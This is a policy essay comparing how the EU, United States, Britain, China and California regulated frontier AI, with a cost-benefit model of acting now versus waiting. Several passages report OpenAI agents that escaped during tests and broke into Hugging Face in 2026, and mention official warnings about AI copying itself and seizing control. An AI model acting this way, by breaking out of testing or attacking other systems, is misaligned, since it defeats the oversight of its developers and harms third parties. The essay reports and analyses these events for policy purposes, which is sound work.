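Congress and the EU faced the same models, improving at the same rate, but only the EU imposed lasting duties on their developers. The speed of AI progress alone therefore cannot explain why Congress failed to do so. The comparison cannot identify the cause, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. The EU had a large AI bill half finished when ChatGPT appeared, its legislation faced no filibuster or presidential veto, and most of the leading developers were based outside the EU.

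The AI Act is a cleaner test because the same institutions passed both of its main parts in one law. The rules for frontier models stayed on schedule, while the high-risk rules were delayed. If the speed of AI progress were the main obstacle, the frontier rules should have been the ones delayed. The high-risk rules probably fell behind because their technical detail depended on consensus among national standards bodies, while independent experts drafted the frontier code. The high-risk rules also cover far more companies, so more companies had a reason to ask for a delay.

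Missing tools cannot be the whole explanation either, because Britain had a better testing team than the EU when its ministers let their bill lapse, and the EU legislated without the tools it needed. Britain also had no serious veto point, which shows that a government can fail to act even when nobody can block it. This comparison is imperfect too, because Britain is a smaller market that AI companies could more easily leave, and its ministers had more reason than EU officials to worry about rivalry.

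American states have tried to make up for their lack of expertise by setting up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) found that 31 states had done so and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports dwelt more on benefits than on risks, which they tended to treat briefly. Earlier research cited in the study found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. But legislators who already want to regulate are more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the laws.

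California is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because the same senator put two frontier AI bills before the same governor a year apart. The second bill kept the disclosure rules but dropped most of the provisions that would have cost developers money or restricted a release, most likely because of opposition.

New York's RAISE Act shrank in much the same way, but its final text was modelled on California's, so it is not independent confirmation. Between California's two bills, the opposition changed, but an expert group also published its report and the federal government revoked its own reporting rule. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what opponents can remove from a bill than of why the second one passed.

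A measure's jurisdiction may be a better predictor of whether it passes than its text. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods predict whether AI policies pass. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. A language model scored 0.80 when given the text of the measure and 0.89 when also given information about earlier events. The result fits an explanation based on veto points but does not prove it, because the collection is heavily American and, as Le, Bui and colleagues warn, jurisdiction and outcome are hard to separate in it.

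Le and colleagues also counted 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 became law. That 2.5% rate is slightly higher than the rate for bills on all subjects in 2023 and 2024, and some of the current Congress's bills could still pass.

### China: fast on content, slower on catastrophe

China's government faces few veto points. Its ministries can issue binding rules without waiting for the national legislature, and they have done so quickly. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* lists rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic voices and faces in early 2023, and on generative AI that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

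Rules on AI services that imitate human companions moved faster still. Regulators published a draft in December 2025 and the final version on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The process took about seven months, compared with 39 for the EU's AI Act. But the rules covered a much narrower subject, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version left out customer-service bots and productivity tools.

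China also controls the release of models, which no American law does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a public AI service could influence opinion or mobilize people, its provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. A 2025 national standard lists 31 risks to check, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers took the 2023 rules seriously enough to hold back chatbots for months until the rules were final.

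Chinese officials enforce these rules. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* reports that by June 2025 a campaign in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 items and taken over 2,700 AI agents offline. Nationally, penalties have mainly concerned content and registration. In 2026 regulators also punished apps for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

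On catastrophic risk, China has mostly relied on guidance. An official framework of September 2024 warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Officials expanded it in 2025, and Mills says a third version in September 2026 extended it to AI agents and open-source models. Zhang and colleagues describe the first two versions as non-binding. They also found that a February 2024 draft of the national standard had told developers to watch for self-replication, malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. They list no risks of this kind among the subjects of the final standard.

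Regulators have gone somewhat further on agents. A May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. But The Standard reports that China has only begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for agents.

China also still has no national AI law. In May 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 bills it planned to send to the legislature that year was an AI law (National Law Review, *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). On 4 November the Chinese business news outlet Caixin reported that there was still no unified AI law and that officials were again promising to move faster.

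Chinese officials can act immediately when they want to. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of some of the largest models. A spokesperson said one aim was to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the ministry would take comments on the draft for a month but made companies register such exports from the day of the announcement. The controls restrict who may receive a model abroad, but do not require anyone to test whether it is safe to use in China.

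A government with few veto points can regulate quickly, but it will not necessarily regulate the dangers that worry safety researchers. One likely reason is that Chinese regulators put control of information first, as an Asia Society analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues concludes. Another is that content is easier to regulate. China already had a large system for policing online content, and an official can read a chatbot's answer and see whether it breaks a rule, but there is no equally simple test for loss of control over an AI system. China's record is consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

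Rivalry matters in China too. Mint reports that Beijing wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027. The article quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says the testing rules delayed some launches and drove some companies out of generative AI, but that strict rules have not stopped China from competing. His evidence concerns rules on content, however, and a rule that could halt the training of a leading model might hurt China's ability to compete far more.

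### What the rules leave out

Rules elsewhere are also uneven. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations on 29 kinds of risk. The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight areas, which gives 168 combinations:

| Score | What it means | Share of the 168 combinations |
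|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk | 58% |
| 1 | A mention, but no working provisions | 30% |
| 2 | Specific requirements or recommended practices | 10% |
| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body | 2% |

Alignment and control, the area closest to the fear of runaway AI, had the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, 0.30. Franklin argues that rules depend on what institutions already know how to do, not on the size of the danger. AI companies already test their models, so frameworks cover testing, but no ministry has a ready-made way to handle sudden job losses across an economy. China followed the same pattern when it extended its content controls to chatbots.

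Company policies scored higher than the law on some of the most serious risks. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3. On security and conflict, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the Act scored 0.5. But a score of 2 doesn't reflect how easily a company can withdraw a provision. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause seven weeks before Franklin published the scores.

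One person assigned the scores, which record whether a provision exists, not how good it is. The average is also a poor summary. If each of the 21 documents dealt fully with six risks and ignored the other 23, the average would be 0.62, almost the same as the real figure, although each document would be excellent in its own field. The 2% figure is more informative, because it means only three or four of the 168 combinations had any enforcement behind them. Franklin published in April 2026, before the EU could fine frontier developers.

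*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a larger study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of this picture. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents and found that risks from many interacting agents and the devaluation of human work were among the least covered. Hung and colleagues used the same model for their study of federal documents, so the two studies may share some errors.

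### How long earlier technologies took

The table compares AI with four older technologies in the United States to help judge whether three years is a long time to wait for a safety law. The starting dates are debatable, because officials rarely acknowledge a danger as clearly as governments did at Bletchley.

| Technology | Danger recognised | Binding national rule | Years | Part played by disasters |
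|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1933: the FDA asks for a stronger law | 1938: makers must show that a new drug is safe before selling it | 5 | Large: a poisonous medicine ended the deadlock |
| Aviation | 1908: a passenger dies in an Army trial flight | 1926: federal licences for pilots and checks on aircraft | 18 | Moderate: crashes frightened customers |
| Car safety | 1924: a national conference on road deaths | 1966: a law requiring federal safety standards for cars | 42 | Small: most crashes killed only a few people |
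| Nuclear power | 1945: atomic bombs destroy two Japanese cities | 1946: government monopoly; 1954: licences for private reactors | 1 to 9 | Large: the bombs came first |
| Frontier AI, EU | 2023: Bletchley declaration | 2025: duties apply; 2026: fines become possible | 2 to 3 | None |
| Frontier AI, US federal law | 2023: Bletchley declaration | None in force | 3 so far | Small: the break-ins killed nobody |

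The medicines bill had been stuck in Congress for more than four years when, in the autumn of 1937, a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a toxic solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill the following June. Congress acted quickly after the disaster because a bill was ready, as Kingdon would have predicted.

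Aircraft makers wanted regulation. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history of the period, industry leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Nervous people avoided flying, so a safer industry sold more tickets. AI developers have less to gain commercially from safety standards, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be their customers.

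The case of cars shows most clearly that technology is not always to blame for slow law. Cars changed gradually and their danger was obvious, yet tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads each year before Congress acted. Manufacturers had long blamed drivers, but Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader, and the company's president apologized before a Senate panel in March 1966. The scandal drew attention to car safety in a way that decades of separate crashes had not, and the law passed that September.

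Regulation came fastest for nuclear power, in conditions that AI does not share. The US government had built the technology itself and kept it secret, so in 1946 there was no private nuclear industry to oppose a federal monopoly. Even for nuclear power, international rules came only after an accident. Franklin writes that aviation, nuclear power and finance all had plans for coordinating across borders before a major incident. But governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the global financial crisis.

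Measured in years, AI law has not been slow. The EU took less time than the United States needed for medicines, aviation or cars, and it acted without waiting for mass deaths. Congress has so far taken less time over AI than it did over medicines. A different starting date would usually make the older cases look even slower. For example, Congress passed a law on mislabelled medicines in 1906, 32 years before it required proof of safety.

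AI regulation looks slow only when compared with how fast AI is changing. Between 1908 and 1926, the fastest aircraft became about seven times faster. In the 37 months after Bletchley, METR's time horizon would have grown about 39-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 600-fold if it doubled every four. Aircraft speed and software task length are different measures, and neither measures danger directly, but the gap is too wide for the choice of measure to fully explain. If Congress took five years to pass a law on frontier AI, as it did for medicines, the law would arrive in late 2028. At the seven-month doubling rate, models would by then be handling tasks about 380 times as long as those of November 2023.

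## The argument for waiting, tested against the cases

A safety law that arrives in 2028 is too late only if an earlier one would have done more good than harm. Critics of AI regulation doubt that it would have, because they think legislators acting in 2023 or 2024 would probably have chosen bad rules and everyone would then have been stuck with them.

### Why critics preferred to wait

The best-known case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. They argue that a new model can appear overnight, but hospitals and factories need years to reorganize around it, so governments have time to notice problems and respond. For example, after the "flash crash"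 of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

Rules written too early can also preserve categories that make little sense. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, a program that reads scanned forms falls under the same rules as one that refuses claims. Licences for powerful models could reduce competition and leave many products dependent on one company's model, so a single flaw would expose them all. Worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers shared the same flaws. Licensing would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access to models that safety work requires.

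In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, criticized the RAISE Act while it was still a bill. He argues that the danger of chemical and biological weapons comes from access to the materials, so a law about models targets the wrong thing. He also asks why a developer that has passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before release. But an audit may only check whether the company followed its own plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

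Critics add that existing protections cover many of the feared harms. Controls on dangerous pathogens work whether a terrorist learned from a chatbot or a library. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that AI risks in general resemble older risks more than either side admits. California's suit against OpenAI under older laws supports the critics' view, although the federal hacking law's focus on intent shows that existing law has gaps.

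Some predicted dangers have also failed to appear or turned out to have other causes. Many people feared that AI-generated fakes would corrupt elections. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem".

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says a measure needs stronger justification if it restricts people before harm has appeared, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It notes that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

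The break-ins of 2026 weaken part of this argument. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas encryption companies did not commit the crimes that officials feared. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected risks to come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, but these agents escaped during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do.

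They also found some support for their view, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from capable of serious harm. If dangers usually become visible this early, waiting is safer than it looks. But *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

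Narayanan and Kapoor support some government action, including transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes. So the dispute is about rules that restrict developers because of dangers that may never materialize.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government can pass a restrictive rule now or wait a year. Let *M* be the cost of a bad rule, *q*₁ the chance of choosing one now, and *q*₂ the chance of choosing one after a year of learning. Let *H* be the cost of a disaster, and *p* the chance that it happens during that year and that the rule would have prevented it. Waiting is better if:

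(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *M* > *p* × *H*

Suppose waiting cuts the chance of a $20 billion mistake from 50% to 20%. This saves an expected $6 billion (0.3 × $20 billion). If waiting also brings a 1% chance of a $500 billion harm that the rule would have prevented, its expected cost is $5 billion, so waiting is slightly better. At 2%, the expected cost is $10 billion, so acting now is better. The two choices are equal at 1.2%.

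The value of *p* depends on the rule as well as the danger. If the chance of a disaster is 4% but the rule would stop only one in four such disasters, *p* is 1%. A badly designed rule therefore strengthens the case for waiting even when the danger is real.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. It treats the $20 billion mistake as a rule that costs $2 billion a year for ten years.

| Assumptions | Saved by waiting | Expected harm | Better choice |
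|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of harm | $6 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 2% chance of harm | $6 billion | $10 billion | Act |
| 2% chance, but half the damage can be repaired | $6 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 1% chance of an irreversible harm worth $5 trillion | $6 billion | $50 billion | Act |
| 1% chance, but AI changes so fast that a year's learning cuts the chance of a mistake only to 40% | $2 billion | $5 billion | Act |
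| 1% chance, and legislators can repeal a bad rule after two years | $1.2 billion | $5 billion | Act |
| 2% chance, and a bad rule lasts 20 years | $12 billion | $10 billion | Wait |

The case for acting is stronger when a harm is irreversible, because nobody can repair the damage afterwards and such harms are often very large. For a $5 trillion harm, acting is better than waiting once *p* exceeds 0.12%.

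Fast growth in capability makes waiting less useful because lessons from this year's models go out of date sooner and next year's models may be more dangerous. If *p* starts at 1% and doubles every year, three years of waiting cost $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, or $35 billion in total. Waiting can save at most $10 billion in this example, which is the whole expected cost of choosing a bad rule now. Even if *p* stays at 1%, three years cost about $15 billion. So even when a one-year delay is justified, a three-year delay may not be.

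The case for waiting is stronger when a rule is hard to repeal, which depends on who made the rule. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules in about eight months. Repealing an act of Congress means getting past the same committees, filibuster and veto that make it hard to pass one. The critics' worry about permanence is therefore strongest for federal statutes. Legislators can reduce the problem with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date. Ojanen and colleagues mention such clauses among the tools for keeping law adaptable. But a good law with a sunset clause also expires unless Congress renews it.

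The model's main weakness is that nobody knows *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no record of similar events and no precise theory from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the expected harm lies between $0.5 billion and $50 billion, and the model can support either side.

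That uncertainty is not a reason to wait, because the harm a bad rule would do is also uncertain, as they acknowledge. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 doesn't settle the question either. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, three years would pass without one about 97% of the time. At 2% the figure would be about 94%, and even at 10% it would be about 73%. We can't tell from three such years whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, although that difference reverses the answer in the example.

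### Did compute thresholds pick the wrong target?

Thresholds based on training compute are a good test of the claim that early rules go out of date. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) estimated how far a developer could get around them by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in this inference compute as worth about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude).

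A model trained with 10^24 calculations falls well below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. If it uses 10,000 (10^4) times as much computing to answer, the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, so it performs like a model trained with about 10^26.8 calculations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The studies he cites suggest a range of 0.5 to 1 for the 0.7 figure, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28.

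In practice the gain is smaller for many tasks. Longer computing helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and with many methods the results eventually stop improving. Also, if each answer takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. A wealthy attacker could still afford a few hard tasks, but large-scale misuse would cost far more.

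Thresholds have also kept some of their value. Computing used for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning still counts toward SB 53's threshold, and larger training runs continue to improve models, according to Bengio and colleagues. SB 53 failed to cover the July break-in because of its definition of an incident, not its threshold.

An outdated threshold can miss a dangerous smaller model, in which case the public gets no more protection than if the government had waited. That is a reason to improve the threshold, but a weak reason to have no rule. A fixed threshold can also start to cover ordinary models as developers use more computing power to train them. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will reach 10^26 operations by 2026, and that the number will grow rapidly afterwards. If the threshold does come to cover ordinary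 models, SB 53's revenue test spares smaller companies most of the law's duties.

Ord suggests covering models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to benefit from computing for a long time. He admits this would make the boundary less clear. The FRONTIER Act's test of how much a company spends on AI development avoids some of the problem, because it does not depend on the size of any one training run.

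### What compliance might cost

Most estimates of what AI rules cost are predictions, and some come from AI models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) compared official figures with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which he asked to act as compliance officers. He later used a similar method on the RAISE Act and on a broad California bill about automated decisions.

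| Rule | Source of estimate | Cost to one company |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for frontier developers | Official figure, shared among 15 companies | 333 hours a year |
| The same reporting rule | Three AI models | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| RAISE Act as a bill in June 2025 | Several AI models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
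| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Study for the state | About $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year |
| California's AB 1018, on automated decisions | Four AI models | $2 million to $6 million over ten years |

Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic", and the three AI models' answers for the reporting rule differ by a factor of four. Official figures are unreliable too. A federal audit office found that one agency had underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and that another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high. Three industry groups told the Commerce Department that its figure for the reporting rule was much too low.

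Even the high estimates look small for a frontier developer. At $148 an hour, a rate Rinehart gives for outside cybersecurity consultants, 2,810 hours of paperwork would cost about $416,000. That is about 0.4% of the training cost of a $100 million model, the minimum in the RAISE bill. The share would be much smaller for the leading models of late 2027, which could cost $1 billion to $3 billion each, according to projections cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

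The critics have a stronger case against broad rules. The state's study estimated that California's privacy rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year, because they could apply to tens of thousands of businesses. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost, and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the Act had detailed duties for general-purpose models. A €400,000 cost is negligible for Google but would take up two-fifths of a start-up's €1 million budget, so such rules can protect large companies from new competitors.

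SB 53's revenue test largely avoids that effect. Most large developers also fought SB 1047, and they would have had less reason to if they had expected it to shield them from competition.

These estimates mostly leave out delayed releases, which could be the largest cost. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose about $42 million if it could sell nothing for a month, roughly 100 times the high estimate for paperwork. A law that lets the government stop a model's release therefore needs much stronger justification than one that only requires the company to report on the model.

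Regulation can also speed up the adoption of useful technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal position was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules in 2016. Registrations and commercial uses then grew quickly. They call the choice between regulation and the spread of technology a false one, so their essay gives little support to people who oppose every AI rule.

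### What governments did with the time

Waiting reduces the chance of a mistake only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime. California may have learned something, since its November 2026 recommendations address AI systems that do AI research, which SB 1047 did not. But while the state waited for a better plan, it went without SB 1047's audits and broader incident reporting.

The EU's experience with high-risk systems supports the critics more clearly, because the EU set duties before the standards existed and then had to postpone those duties. Britain waited and built an excellent testing institute, but ministers have not turned its findings into law.

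Washington made the worst use of the time. It kept its testing centre but revoked developers' duty to give officials information. It also did little to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restrictions on models. Building it would mean, for example, better cyber defences for hospitals and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that the government's record on such work has been "underwhelming" and blame years of accumulated veto points and procedures, which also stop safety bills.

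Winter and Bullock's case for building up government capacity assumes that there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that such a technology will eventually need some government oversight. People who reject the first assumption have less reason to hurry, but cyber defences for hospitals would be useful even if these people are right.

### Rules that mainly produce information

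A government can also require developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents while it decides whether to restrict them. When Biden signed his order, Lawfare welcomed its reporting requirement as a source of "much-needed insight". Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements and incident reports among their "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. Such rules are easy to correct if they turn out badly, because a company can stop filing reports far more readily than it can recover a market it lost during a ban.

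If a reporting rule in the model costs the industry $50 million in a year and reduces the chance of a later mistake from 20% to 10%, waiting saves $8 billion, less the $50 million. Waiting then remains the better choice until *p* reaches about 1.6%, up from 1.2%. The reports make waiting safer but can't stop a disaster on their own, so at 2% the government should still impose the restrictive rule.

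The main objection is that transparency laws may take the place of stronger protections. Legislators who have passed one can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that the state should see how the law works before doing more. SB 53 partly supports this worry, since it replaced a bill that could have stopped a dangerous release. But Newsom asked for stronger powers less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

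Reporting rules also produce little useful information if companies don't have to report the most important events. In California, Newsom's change of course followed an attack that the public learned about from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from SB 53. The EU's wider rules produced reports, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that those rules also have important limits. It illustrates the danger of underreporting with two incidents that became public later, one involving the software repository RubyGems in May 2026 and the other an Australian government health portal in June.

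No one has to act on information, even when it is good. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but legislators can ignore the recommendations. Legislators would also need another law to restore the yearly audits they cut from SB 53 before passing it.
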